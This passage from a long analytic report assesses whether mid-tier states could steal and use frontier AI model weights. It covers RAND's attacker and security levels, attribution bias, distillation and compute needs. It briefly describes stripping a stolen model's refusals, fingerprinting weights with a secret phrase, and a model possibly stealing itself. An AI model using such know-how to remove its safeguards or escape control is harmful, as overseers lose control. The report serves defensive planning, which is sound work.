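Proofpoint writes that people frequently attributed the hacking group Bitter to India "non-publicly", without clearly documenting why. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galazin, Klinger and colleagues, 2024), the firm's December 2024 account of an attack on a Turkish defence organisation, connected the campaign only with the interests of a South Asian government, according to Apostol. Proofpoint publicly made the case for attributing Bitter to India the following year. The Record also notes that earlier assessments had stopped short of definitely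 attributing the group to the Indian state.

Proofpoint may have waited because it needed more evidence, and the study of 122 domains did add some, so this sequence doesn't prove that politics caused the delay. American diplomacy can't explain why Kaspersky, a Russian company, didn't name SideWinder's sponsor. Check Point is Israeli, and Israel has had diplomatic relations with the UAE since 2020, but the company may have left out the state because its evidence concerned only the group.

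Even a modest reluctance to name friendly states would distort a list based on public reports. Suppose a rival and a friend of the United States each hack ten companies a year, and researchers publicly name the rival in six cases but the friend in only two. A list based on those reports would make the rival look three times as active. A list based on formal government accusations could leave out the friend altogether.

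Reading more widely helps a little. Chinese firms publish readily on hackers from India, Vietnam and South Korea, though they have political biases of their own, and Japan's response centre has followed APT-C-60 for years without needing to name its sponsor. Counting attacks by group before deciding on sponsors also helps, because it keeps Stealth Falcon's Windows zero-day on the list even though its discoverers didn't mention the UAE.

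The unpublished cases may resemble the published ones, in which most victims are ministries, embassies and armies, so the gap in the public record is not evidence that friendly states steal as much from companies as China does. A company with access to private intelligence reports could check this for its own industry. It should ask the supplier of those reports specifically about friendly states, because the supplier may not volunteer the information.

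## What mid-tier means when AI companies plan their security

"Mid-tier" can describe a country with middling abilities overall, or a break-in that takes a middling amount of effort. The second meaning matters more to an AI company, because the company has to withstand particular operations against its own network. Its threat model describes the attackers it plans for, what they want and what they can do. That model therefore needs some way to measure how much effort an operation takes.

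### RAND's five operational capacities

AI security documents often use a scale from the US research organisation RAND. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts hacking operations into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, by the people, money, time and access behind them. Each capacity has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, which is the protection a company needs to stop most operations of that capacity.

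| Operation | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access | RAND's examples | Protection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks | SL1 |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Individual professionals; capable groups on low-priority work | SL2 |
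| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure, but no existing access to the target | Criminal syndicates; industrial espionage organisations; also insiders, who have access but fewer resources | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100, some of them skilled in human spying or physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, plus state help such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Many leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | SL4 |
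| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few highest priorities of the most capable states | SL5 |

RAND grades individual operations, so one state can appear at several levels. It estimates that the top states can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but that only a handful of their operations reach OC5. A capable group's untargeted attacks rank at only OC2. Similarly, APT32's bulk phishing of Chinese officials would rank well below Cobalt Kitty, the operation in which it spent a year inside a corporation's network.

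The figures are rough upper limits. An operation is OC3 if it is no more capable than ten professionals working for several months, and anything clearly bigger is OC4, even if it involves far fewer than 100 people. If "several months" means six, OC3 stops at about five person-years of work, while OC4 extends to 100 person-years. Many operations by mid-tier states probably fall between those two limits, where a team of 20 and a team of 90 are both classed as OC4.

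RAND also assumes that each level includes all the abilities of the levels below it. This keeps the scale simple but doesn't fit every group. The Pakistan-linked hackers that Lumen studied apparently had people who could plant devices in or near a diplomatic office, which suggests OC4, yet malware from the same circle of groups couldn't reliably send stolen passwords back to the hackers. Planting a device may also take less skill than it seems. The company that makes the equipment Lumen found traces of also sells a $180 USB cable that, RAND notes, can give an attacker full remote control of a computer.

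### What the security levels require

SL1 and SL2 are mostly ordinary good practice, such as prompt updates, hardware security keys for login, and keeping model weights only on servers. SL3 is a bigger step, because the company has to assume that the attacker is an employee, controls an employee's computer, or has a zero-day. The company must cut the number of people who can reach the weights and let the rest use them only through software that makes copying difficult. It also needs two independent layers of security, in case one fails.

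At SL4, the company no longer relies on software alone for its most important protections. It uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, and it adopts confidential computing, in which the processor isolates data from the rest of the computer while working on it. SL4 requires four independent layers of security, and SL5 requires eight. At SL5, the company also keeps most copies of the weights on a network with no outside connection.

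The limit on data leaving the machines works because weights are large. At a megabyte per second, an intruder could copy a one-terabyte model in under 12 days. At ten kilobytes per second, it would take more than three years, even with full control of the server. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful, but others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. A company serving millions of customers has to send out a lot of data, so it can impose a tight limit only where it has separated the weights from the answers it sends to customers.

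RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed much more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. The levels are therefore better grounded for crime than for espionage, which makes them less useful for planning against mid-tier states.

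A company also can't make up for a weakness in one area by spending more in another. RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, from stolen passwords to armed break-ins, and several could succeed on their own. If a forgotten copy of the weights sat on a poorly protected server, the company's other precautions would do little to protect them.

### Rankings of whole countries

The best-known country rankings measure much more than the ability to break into a company. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, judges states in seven categories: strategy, command, intelligence, dependence on digital technology, security, global leadership and offensive capability. First-tier states have world-leading strengths in every category, and second-tier states have them in some. Third-tier states have strengths or potential strengths but also serious weaknesses.

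IISS's *Cyber Capabilities and National Power* (2021) covers 15 states and describes Vietnam and India as at earlier stages of development. According to Breaking Defense's *US ‘Retains Clear Superiority’ In Cyber; China Rising* (2021), the United States was the only country in the first tier, and China and Russia were in the second. The third tier included Vietnam, India, Iran and North Korea, but also Japan, Indonesia and Malaysia.

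The tier also includes Japan and Malaysia, so it is a poor guide to who might steal something and gives little support for grouping Vietnam and India with Iran and North Korea as attackers. The study also described North Korea's techniques as fairly basic and the country as lacking the capability for sustained or sophisticated operations. If that was right, APT32's record was already better than North Korea's in those respects, although Vietnam and North Korea shared a tier. A commentary on the site OODA Loop criticises the study for not stating the assumptions behind its judgements, which makes them hard to check.

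A second IISS volume, published in 2023, added ten states, including Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. According to Asia Pacific Defence Reporter's summary, the volume found that Turkey was not a world leader in any of the seven categories, mainly because of how the country is governed. The Emirates used hacking for intelligence, especially surveillance, and had enough money to buy foreign services. That buying power matters more to a defender than the overall verdict, and fits Stealth Falcon's apparent history of acquiring zero-days.

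Harvard's Belfer Center's *National Cyber Power Index 2022* (Voo, Hemani and Cassidy, 2022) instead scores 30 states on eight objectives, including surveillance at home, foreign intelligence, defence, growing domestic industry and making money. For each objective, it combines a state's capability, based on 29 indicators, with its intent, judged from its strategies, rhetoric and attributed operations.

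| State | IISS | Harvard index, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | Third tier (2021) | 8th |
| India | Third tier (2021) | 26th |
| Turkey | World leader in no category (2023) | 23rd |
| United Arab Emirates | Known for surveillance; able to buy foreign services (2023) | Not covered |
| South Korea | Not covered | 7th |
| Pakistan | Not covered | Not covered |
| Iran, for comparison | Third tier (2021) | 10th |
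| North Korea, for comparison | Third tier (2021) | 14th |

Vietnam's eighth place is much less alarming than it looks. It rose from 20th in 2020 because its ranking for intent went from 16th to third, while its capability ranking hardly moved. The index also ranks Israel 19th, although most security teams would probably consider Israel's hackers more formidable than Vietnam's. Voo and colleagues suspect that Israel hides much of its capability, and say that secretive states will rank too low.

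Voo and colleagues say they don't measure technical sophistication because public data doesn't allow it. Their information on attacks comes from public databases, including the Council on Foreign Relations' tracker, so the reluctance to name friendly states affects the index too. The objective closest to economic espionage combines stealing technology with legal ways of building an industry, such as funding research, so it doesn't measure theft separately. Vietnam ranks second for surveillance at home but only around the middle for foreign intelligence, which is consistent with APT32's long record of spying on Vietnamese people.

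The rankings can give a rough idea of which governments have the money and institutions to improve, but a company can't use them to set its security level, because states don't divide their effort evenly. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, describes a suggestion by the scholars Kello and Harknett that states with limited resources could concentrate on a few targets critical to their interests. It adds that mid-tier states can build their own capabilities, work with stronger allies or use private companies. A government could do all three to obtain one AI model without changing its rank in the Harvard index.

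### Where APT32 falls on RAND's scale

OC3 fits much of what APT32 does. RAND's examples at that level include industrial espionage organisations, and ten experienced people could plausibly have run most of the intrusions that researchers have described. The group borrows many of its tools, usually gets in by tricking someone and, if QiAnXin is right, has used zero-days mainly in specialised products. Where investigators found how the group got in, it had used emails, websites or software, never a bribed employee or a planted device. South China Morning Post's *How Vietnamese hackers are following China's lead to steal intellectual property* describes the group as copying some of China's methods on a much smaller scale.

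The best argument for rating the group OC4 is its endurance. In Cobalt Kitty it stayed in the victim's network for at least a year, prepared replacement backdoors in advance and fought the defenders for weeks. Ten people could have done this, but only by working well beyond RAND's "several months". A small team would also have found it hard to prepare malware for China's home-grown computers alongside its other work.

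APT32 probably gets state help too. If it works for the government, as seems likely, it has the legal cover that RAND lists as an OC4 resource, at least inside Vietnam. The government could also order a Vietnamese phone company or internet provider to help. RAND warns that companies are harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services use state power at home. APT32 could therefore mount an OC4 operation against an office in Hanoi but only an OC3 operation against one in San Francisco.

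The group's many campaigns are weaker evidence for OC4 than they seem. In late 2025 it was sending malicious updates to Vietnamese investors, had access to the network of a construction company and was attacking Chinese targets. These campaigns suggest a fairly large organisation, or several teams sharing tools, but RAND's levels depend on the effort put into each operation. Ten teams of ten would count as one team of 100 only if someone could put them all on the same target.

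Public sources don't establish how many people work for APT32 or what they cost. RAND cites an estimate, based on a defector's account from 2015, that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on hacking, but there seems to be no comparable public figure for APT32. Even if there were one, it would need adjusting, because a million dollars pays for many more programmers in Vietnam than in California. It is also unclear whether the group could call on Vietnamese spies abroad to recruit an employee or enter a building.

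OC3 is a reasonable label for APT32's ordinary work, and its best operations reach the lower part of OC4. Moderate confidence in the first rating seems right because there are many examples, but confidence in the upper limit should be low. None of the known foreign corporate victims was obviously valuable enough to justify Vietnam's full effort, so the record may not include one.

### What companies plan to withstand

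When RAND published its scale, several AI companies already had policies that based a model's protection on its abilities. RAND wrote that these policies often defined their levels by the attackers a model should be safe from, but did not yet specify concrete security measures.

As of May 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a security standard meant to stop criminal gangs, terrorist groups, corporate espionage teams, most insiders, and state programmes that used broad, untargeted methods. It excluded state programmes that specifically targeted the company, for example with novel attacks or by compromising insiders. A deliberate attempt by APT32 to steal Anthropic's weights would have been outside the standard, even if it took no more effort than an OC3 operation by criminals. Anthropic's standard depended partly on who was attacking and why, while RAND's categories depend on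 the resources used.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework tied its recommendations to RAND's levels, from SL2 for some dangerous abilities up to SL4 for a model that could automate AI research. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework listed protections such as access controls and several layers of defence, without choosing a RAND level. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asked signatories to say which attackers their security was meant to stop. They had to include insiders, outsiders not working for a state, and any other attackers they expected, so each company could decide whether to include state hackers.

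None of these four documents singled out a country such as Vietnam or Pakistan. Companies have good reason not to, since naming a country would cause diplomatic trouble and quickly date the policy. But the omission also lets a company promise protection against "most" attackers without saying whether it has considered a particular government. Companies revise their policies often, so these may have changed since.

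#### Secrets that fit in someone's head

A thief might prefer the methods behind a model, such as a cheaper way of training, to the model itself. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to these methods. It keeps the five operational capacities and adds five matching levels of protection for the methods.

Insights are harder to guard than weights because they exist in code, documents, conversations and people's memories. An employee can reveal one in a conference talk or over dinner, and limiting the data that leaves a server doesn't prevent that. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated spying through people as highly feasible even for the weakest attackers. An operation could therefore succeed against a well-protected company without unusual technical skill.

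A mid-tier state might still get less from a training method than from a model's weights, because the method is useful only to someone with the data, engineers and computing power to train a model. But a state without those resources could sell or pass the method to one that has them.

The framework doesn't specify which country companies should plan against or which level they should choose. A company could reasonably want SL4 protection for its weights but only SL2 for its insights if it thought the weights were in more danger. RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) leaves a similar choice open for regulation. It compares four approaches, from self-regulation to standards enforced by the US government, and considers government enforcement the most likely to bring about protection against states, though it would also burden the industry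 most.

#### A draft standard for the strongest attackers

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding document. It is a draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with AI companies and government specialists, and is written to defend against OC5, RAND's top level of attacker. Its threat model refers to "the world's most cyber-capable institutions" without naming a country. It covers theft of research secrets and attempts to corrupt a model, as well as theft of weights.

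Under the draft, the main research network would stay disconnected from the outside world, and the weights would sit in even more isolated enclaves, each inside a single building. Larger transfers between enclaves would have to go on encrypted disks. This could make it impractical to train one model across several sites, which Thiergart and colleagues list as an open problem. They also doubt that private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help.

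These measures would also protect against most of what APT32, Sea Turtle or Patchwork is known to do, since RAND's higher security levels include the lower ones. The draft leaves out measures aimed specifically at stopping an AI model from stealing itself, though some of its defences would also help prevent that. The draft isn't a commitment by any company. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but the draft says that listing them doesn't imply they endorse all of it.

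The Task Force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, because secure buildings and chips take years to plan. *Securing AI Model Weights* had also called for an early start. The 2026 research agenda *AI Security Priorities* still describes protecting weights from top-tier attackers as one of the hardest problems in AI security. Until companies can reach SL5, one that plans only for the strongest attackers could neglect cheaper SL3 and SL4 measures that would stop a mid-tier state now. RAND recommends getting one level working well before spending heavily on the next, while starting early on the items that take longest.

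### When attackers have AI tools

In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in attacks by people using AI tools, according to CyberScoop. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. This is mildly reassuring for a company with solid defences, but less so for anyone who uses RAND's scale to tell a modest attacker from a serious one, because speed, cost and persistence are a large part of what the scale measures.

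RAND defines OC3 as an operation comparable to ten professionals, so three people whose AI tools do the work of seven more would qualify. On this reading, AI lets attackers move up a level while the definitions of the levels stay the same. The move from OC3 to OC4 may be the easiest to overlook, because a group already near OC3's limit of about five person-years needs only a little help from AI to pass it, and its staff and budget would look the same as before.

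The security levels are more likely to go out of date. RAND assigned protective measures partly by asking experts which attacks were feasible for each size of operation, and warned that the answers could change substantially. A smaller team may now be able to carry out an attack that only OC4 operations could manage in 2024. For example, AI models can find unknown software flaws, so a zero-day is a weaker sign that a large organisation is behind an attack.

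A group can also become more dangerous by trying more often, without any new technique. RAND scores the feasibility of a single operation, and notes that many attempts have a better combined chance. A team that could once make two serious attempts a year might now make 20. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success and the attempts were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 succeeded. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a company that fixes one weakness may defeat several at once.

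The British findings cover only attacks that someone noticed, so they may leave out the best ones. They also include all kinds of victims, many with much weaker defenses than an AI company. Pakistan's AI-written malware is a warning against overestimating AI tools, though a group with better programmers would probably have got more out of them.

AI is much less help with the parts of an OC4 operation that happen away from a keyboard. It can identify an unhappy employee from public posts and draft the first message, but someone still has to pay that person or make a convincing threat. It can't carry a device into a data centre, grant the hackers immunity from arrest or give them access to a phone company's cables. Getting an agent hired may be an exception, because AI can help with the application, the interview and the work itself, especially if the job is remote.

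A mid-tier group with good AI tools could match the technical labour of an OC4 operation but lack its spies and its access to communications. RAND's security levels combine defences against all three, so a company facing such a group might need SL4's hardware limits on copying before it needs SL4's protection against eavesdropping equipment.

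## Which states belong in an AI company's threat model

A company can work out how to stop an OC3 or OC4 operation without knowing who might attempt one. Before it pays for that protection, though, it will want some idea of whether anyone that strong is likely to try. People who worry about states such as Vietnam usually reason from past spying to future theft, and the reasoning needs four premises:

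1. The state has spied on companies to gain an advantage.
2. It would want a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models that exist at the time.
3. It could get the model out of the company that built it.
4. It could use the model afterwards.

A state can drop out at any of these steps. For example, Pakistan's hackers may not be good enough to get the model, and the UAE may not need to steal what it can buy.

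### A record of spying on companies

Vietnam fits the first premise best. APT32 has broken into foreign manufacturers, consultancies and at least one carmaker, and FireEye once saw it leak a company's information to sway public opinion. Hackers linked to the other five states have targeted arms makers, energy organisations and unnamed businesses, nearly always without a clear commercial purpose.

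South Korea may have a longer record of economic espionage than its hackers' known work suggests. In February 2011 South Korean newspapers reported that agents of the country's intelligence service had entered the Seoul hotel room of an Indonesian delegation in talks to buy South Korean training jets. The service denied it. If the reports were right, the state was spying to help its arms industry make a sale, which fits the definition of economic espionage at least as well as anything APT32 has done.

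The case for including these states is arguably weak. The premise is unproven for most of the six, and even Vietnam seems to have chosen more of its victims to gain leverage over investors or to police people at home than to steal technology. On a strict reading, the argument would fail for nearly every state.

But the strict reading is too narrow, because a state could use a stolen model in its army or intelligence service without ever passing it to a company. A better test is whether the state breaks into foreign organisations to copy files it wants. All six do, if the attributions are right. Dozens of other states would also pass this looser test, so the first premise does little to separate one state from another, and the selection must depend mostly on the other three premises.

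Vietnam's record of hacking companies is still some evidence that it might target an AI company. It suggests that Vietnamese officials will risk a dispute with a foreign firm and that their hackers can operate inside a corporate network. The lack of such a record in another state is weaker evidence that it wouldn't target one, because models worth stealing have existed for only a few years.

### Who has targeted AI and technology firms

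In its report on the technology sector from April 2025 to March 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) attributed more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions to groups linked to China. TechInformed gives the rest of the breakdown: 22% for North Korea, 14.6% for Iran and 4.9% for Russia. With China's exact figure of 58.5%, these shares add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for the six states.

The breakdown may rest on a small number of intrusions, which would make it a weaker reason to leave these states off the list. The smallest total that would produce the four percentages is 41 intrusions, split 24, 9, 6 and 2, though the true total could be much larger. If it was 41, and the six states together were responsible for 5% of such intrusions, there would be a 12% chance of seeing none from them. The breakdown is decent evidence that these states are not major attackers of technology firms, but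 it can't rule out a few cases a year, particularly since CrowdStrike mostly sees its own customers' machines. CrowdStrike already tracks APT32, though, so it would probably have recognised that group's usual tools.

China's lead also depends on CrowdStrike's exclusion of Famous Chollima, a North Korean group whose members get hired as remote IT workers under false identities. CrowdStrike left the group out because its many operations would have obscured the rest. The group accounted for 47% of state-sponsored hands-on intrusions in the sector. If that figure and China's share count the same kind of intrusion, which isn't certain, including the group would cut China's share to about 31% and raise North Korea's to about 59%. CrowdStrike thinks the group mainly wants money, so leaving it out of a count of spies is defensible, but an AI company that hires one of these workers still gives a hostile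 state a login to its systems.

The technology sector figures include chipmakers, consultancies and ordinary software firms, so they don't show how many attacks targeted AI companies. CrowdStrike calls AI capabilities only "likely" a high-value target for China, although Adam Meyers, one of its executives, told the press that they were what China was after.

Evidence about AI companies themselves is more scattered. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation and mentions a bug in an OpenAI meeting room. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence for jobs that involve watching its own staff. In a filing before its stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that it had been a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities", and that state-backed actors could pressure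 employees after they join. The job seekers with false identities sound like Famous Chollima, though the quoted passage names no country.

The best-documented campaigns against AI companies involve distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, lists DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, a weaker claim than that it ordered them.

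There appears to be no public report of any of the six states trying to steal a frontier model's weights. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes a lawsuit Microsoft filed in December 2024 against people who were reselling stolen access to OpenAI's models. One of the named defendants was based in Vietnam, and others were in Hong Kong, Iran and the United Kingdom. Their customers were making non-consensual deepfake images, and nothing in the account ties the defendant in Vietnam to the state. APT32's campaign against Chinese security researchers and large technology companies is more relevant, but it doesn't seem to have targeted models.

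### Would the state want a frontier model?

Any government would probably want a frontier model, but whether it would risk stealing one depends on what it can get through three easier routes.

A state can download an open-weight model, which anyone can run because its developer publishes the weights. Lawfare, a US site on law and security, notes that the Chinese open-weight model Kimi 2.5 came out one to two months after Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. It was less capable than either, so the real gap was longer, probably some months. A model that far behind is likely to be good enough for translating documents, sorting intercepted messages or watching dissidents online. CNAS, a US think tank, reports that China's security services already use models from DeepSeek and others for surveillance and military work. A state that did the same would pay nothing for the weights, and nobody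 outside could see its prompts.

It can also pay for access to the best released models. This is cheap and needs no hardware, but the company can see and block what the customer does. To avoid scrutiny, a customer can use what CNAS calls a transfer station, a business that resells access through a shifting set of accounts and servers. The biggest reseller of access to Anthropic's Claude on Chinese shopping sites has made more than 50,000 sales. But whoever runs the service may be able to read a spy agency's questions. According to CNAS, a US congressional committee found that major resellers route traffic over the networks of Chinese state-linked telecom carriers, so Vietnamese officers would presumably avoid using them for questions about the Chinese navy.

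Distillation is the third route. A developer can train a new model on a stronger model's answers, and can also use the stronger model to clean the training data or grade the new model's attempts at hard problems. None of this requires the stronger model's weights, so most of the protections on RAND's scale don't address it.

Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to campaigns by the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. CNAS cites researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that these exchanges came to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens, the fragments of words that models process. By comparison, the research group Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens in the imitation stage of training its R1 model. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that Anthropic attributed a much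 bigger campaign to Alibaba, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. If those exchanges were as long as Lambert assumed the earlier ones were, they would amount to between 1.4 trillion and 3.8 trillion tokens.

CNAS argues that these companies wouldn't go to such trouble if distillation didn't work. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show how well distillation works. CNAS admits that the strengths of Chinese models could equally come from their developers' focus on science and coding. The evidence also comes only from firms that already had good models, skilled engineers and enough computing power to train models. South Korea, India and the UAE could follow them fairly easily. Pakistan would get much less out of a trillion tokens of Claude's answers, though it could still use a smaller set to teach an open model one narrow skill.

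Together these routes are a serious objection to the second premise, and the objection mostly succeeds for models already on sale. Banerjee similarly argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a stolen frontier model isn't worth much extra if open models are only a couple of months behind. The paper suggests that another country might pay $100 million or more for stolen weights, but gives several reasons to doubt it. It also assumes that only countries competing to build the most advanced AI would buy. A mid-tier state could in principle steal a model to sell or trade, but it would have few customers.

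The premise is stronger for models that nobody can buy or download. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and may never release the version without safeguards. Banerjee thinks such a model could be well worth stealing if it speeds up AI research, though that matters mainly to countries in the AI race. A mid-tier state could have a simpler reason to steal one, which is to find weaknesses in its neighbours' encryption. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. Almost any intelligence service would want a model that could find such weaknesses, and no open model or paid account is a sure substitute.

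In that case, though, the service may not need the weights. The written discovery might fill only a few pages, which, as with a training method, would make it much harder to guard than a terabyte of weights. A state with modest computing power probably has more reason to break into an AI company for this kind of secret than for the model that produced it.

The motive to steal the best secret model is moderate at present and depends heavily on how far that model is ahead of the best open one. If the lead is only a few months and the secret model does nothing special, a government would find the risk of stealing it hard to justify. If the lead grows to two years, or open developers stop publishing, a government that has shown no interest so far could quickly change its mind.

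### Could it get the model out?

These groups' known victims were mostly ministries, embassies and ordinary businesses, many of which had missed updates or reused passwords. No known case involves anything as well guarded as a frontier model's weights. Breaking into an employee's laptop is also much easier than copying a terabyte off a protected server without anyone noticing.

This is a good objection, but it assumes that AI companies are much better defended than they may be. According to Faisal, two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that OpenAI and Anthropic both sit at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify the newspaper's report. Anthropic disputed the claim because RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair complaint, but outsiders can miss weaknesses as well as defences.

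Anthropic's own account is fairly close to the assessment it disputes. In an August 2026 risk report, it described state attackers with novel chains of zero-days as "out of scope" for its current safeguards and added that no frontier developer could meet that standard. This suggests that it still excluded states that specifically targeted the company, as it had in its 2025 policy.

SL3 should stop most of APT32's usual operations, but it is much less certain to stop the group's most sophisticated ones. It also isn't guaranteed to stop every attempt by a weaker group.

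The gap between weak and strong groups is also narrowing. Anthropic (2026) reported in September that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals. Its case studies describe a hacktivist, several people seeking money and a state spy, each of whom sustained campaigns against multiple victims. A year earlier, those campaigns would have required many skilled operators. The victims were presumably easier targets than an AI company, but if a lone hacktivist can now do a team's work, a state that already has a competent team should be able to do considerably more.

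Hacking skill may not be the main limit on what a state can steal. A state can also approach an employee or threaten the employee's relatives at home. Vietnam has shown that it will act in person in a Western city. In 2017 its agents abducted a former oil executive in Berlin, and a German court later convicted a man of helping them. This doesn't establish that Vietnam would use agents to steal a model, but it makes it harder to assume that Vietnam would stick to phishing. A company should treat this mainly as a reason to protect employees who come under pressure. If it distrusts everyone with family in Vietnam, those employees will be less likely to report an approach.

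### Could it use the model?

A small state could put a stolen frontier model to some uses without enormous data centres, though other uses would require them.

A model with a trillion parameters, or weights, of one byte each takes up one terabyte (1,000 gigabytes). An Nvidia H200, a common AI accelerator, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes. That is enough to hold the model and leave 128 gigabytes for working memory, which mostly holds the text of conversations in progress. Such a server costs a few hundred thousand dollars and draws about ten kilowatts, so a government ministry could keep one in its basement.

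The model would also run at a useful speed. Each H200 can read its memory at 4.8 terabytes a second, so the eight together can read the whole model about 38 times a second. If the model had to use every weight to produce each token, it could write up to 38 tokens a second in a single conversation, which is faster than most people read. It could also serve dozens of conversations at once, because each pass through the weights can produce a token for every conversation. Many large models run faster because they use only some of their weights for each token. AI companies rarely disclose the sizes of their models. A model of three trillion parameters would need several linked servers, but even those would be a small purchase for a government.

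Serving a million members of the public at once would take 20,000 servers, or 160,000 accelerators, if each server could handle 50 conversations at a time. Banerjee notes that even Russia couldn't compete with OpenAI on price this way.

Training a successor is harder still. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token of training text. A model with a trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would need 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. An H200 performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, so the single server would need about 1,200 years, and 10,000 H200s would need just under a year. These estimates exclude failed runs and experiments, and the most advanced companies have far more than 10,000 accelerators. CNAS puts the cost of today's training runs at hundreds of millions of dollars and cites a projection by Epoch AI that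 it will pass $1 billion by 2027.

A thief can strip out a stolen model's refusals with a small fraction of the computing power needed to train a model from scratch, because this requires adjusting only a small part of the model. The thief would need engineers who can write software to run an unfamiliar design, and Banerjee points out that weights reveal the model's architecture but little else about how the company built it. Several of the six states have plenty of such engineers. The thief could also distill the copy into a domestic model by generating unlimited training data, and Anthropic would have no accounts to close.

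If open models catch up with a stolen model within a year, the thief's advantage lasts less than a year, and the thief spends part of that time getting the model to run. This matters a great deal to a government that hopes to build an AI industry, but much less to one that wants to read a rival's messages or design one weapon, since it might finish the job before open models catch up.

### Computing power and national plans

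The six states differ more in computing power than in hacking skill. The following figures come from announcements, several from 2025 or earlier, and announced data centres don't always get built.

| State | National plan | Announced computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | A 2021 strategy to be among the top four countries in Southeast Asia, and the top 50 in the world, by 2030 | A $200 million AI data centre planned by the technology company FPT with Nvidia (2024) |
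| Pakistan | A 2025 policy to train a million people in AI by 2030 | 2,000 megawatts of electricity set aside for AI and bitcoin mining (2025), which still leaves the chips to buy |
| Turkey | A strategy for 2021–25 to create 50,000 AI jobs and raise AI's contribution to GDP to 5% | Research supercomputers, including a share in a Spanish one |
| India | The IndiaAI Mission (2024), worth about $1.25 billion | More than 38,000 accelerators for researchers and companies to share (2025) |
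| South Korea | To become one of the top three AI powers, with state support for domestic models | More than 260,000 accelerators, which Nvidia said in October 2025 it would supply to the government and large companies |
| UAE | To be a world leader in AI by 2031 | A one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi, announced in May 2025, with OpenAI and Oracle as operators |

Any of the six states could run a stolen model for its own officials. South Korea has the best prospect of doing more. Its planned hardware could serve a stolen model to the public or train a model of the size in the example. The Abu Dhabi site would have enough power for about 500,000 accelerators, at roughly two kilowatts each including cooling. But American companies are to run the site, and they would be well placed to notice a copy of an American model on their own machines.

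A government's AI ambitions are weak evidence that it intends to steal AI secrets. Nearly every country now has a national AI plan, so Vietnam's 2021 strategy is no more evidence of such an intention than Canada's is. A government that wants a national AI industry could use stolen secrets, but it also wants foreign investment, chips and a good international reputation, which theft could put at risk.

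A state with little computing hardware may gain the most from stealing a model. South Korea can train a respectable model itself, so a theft would save it perhaps a year or two. Pakistan can't, so a stolen copy running on a single server would give its armed forces a model they could not have built. The copy would help only if it were better than the open-weight models they could download for free.

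### What might hold a state back

Friendly states have more to lose from getting caught stealing a model. The UAE and South Korea rely on American chips, which Washington could withhold. India's large technology services industry depends on Western clients, and the United States is Vietnam's biggest export market. A government that weighed these risks would usually conclude that stealing one model wasn't worth it.

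Governments don't always weigh gains and losses that way. Turkey, a NATO ally of the United States, took delivery of a Russian air-defence system in 2019 despite American warnings, and the United States imposed sanctions the following year. Pakistan has less to lose in chips or technology contracts and already gets many of its weapons from China.

Deterrence also works only if the victim can identify the thief. Banerjee describes how a company could train its model to respond distinctively to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on any service it suspected of running a stolen copy. This would make it dangerous for a state to publish the weights or sell access to them, but the company could not test a copy that never left an intelligence agency's own network. The risk of exposure is therefore more likely to change how a state uses a stolen model than to stop it from stealing one.

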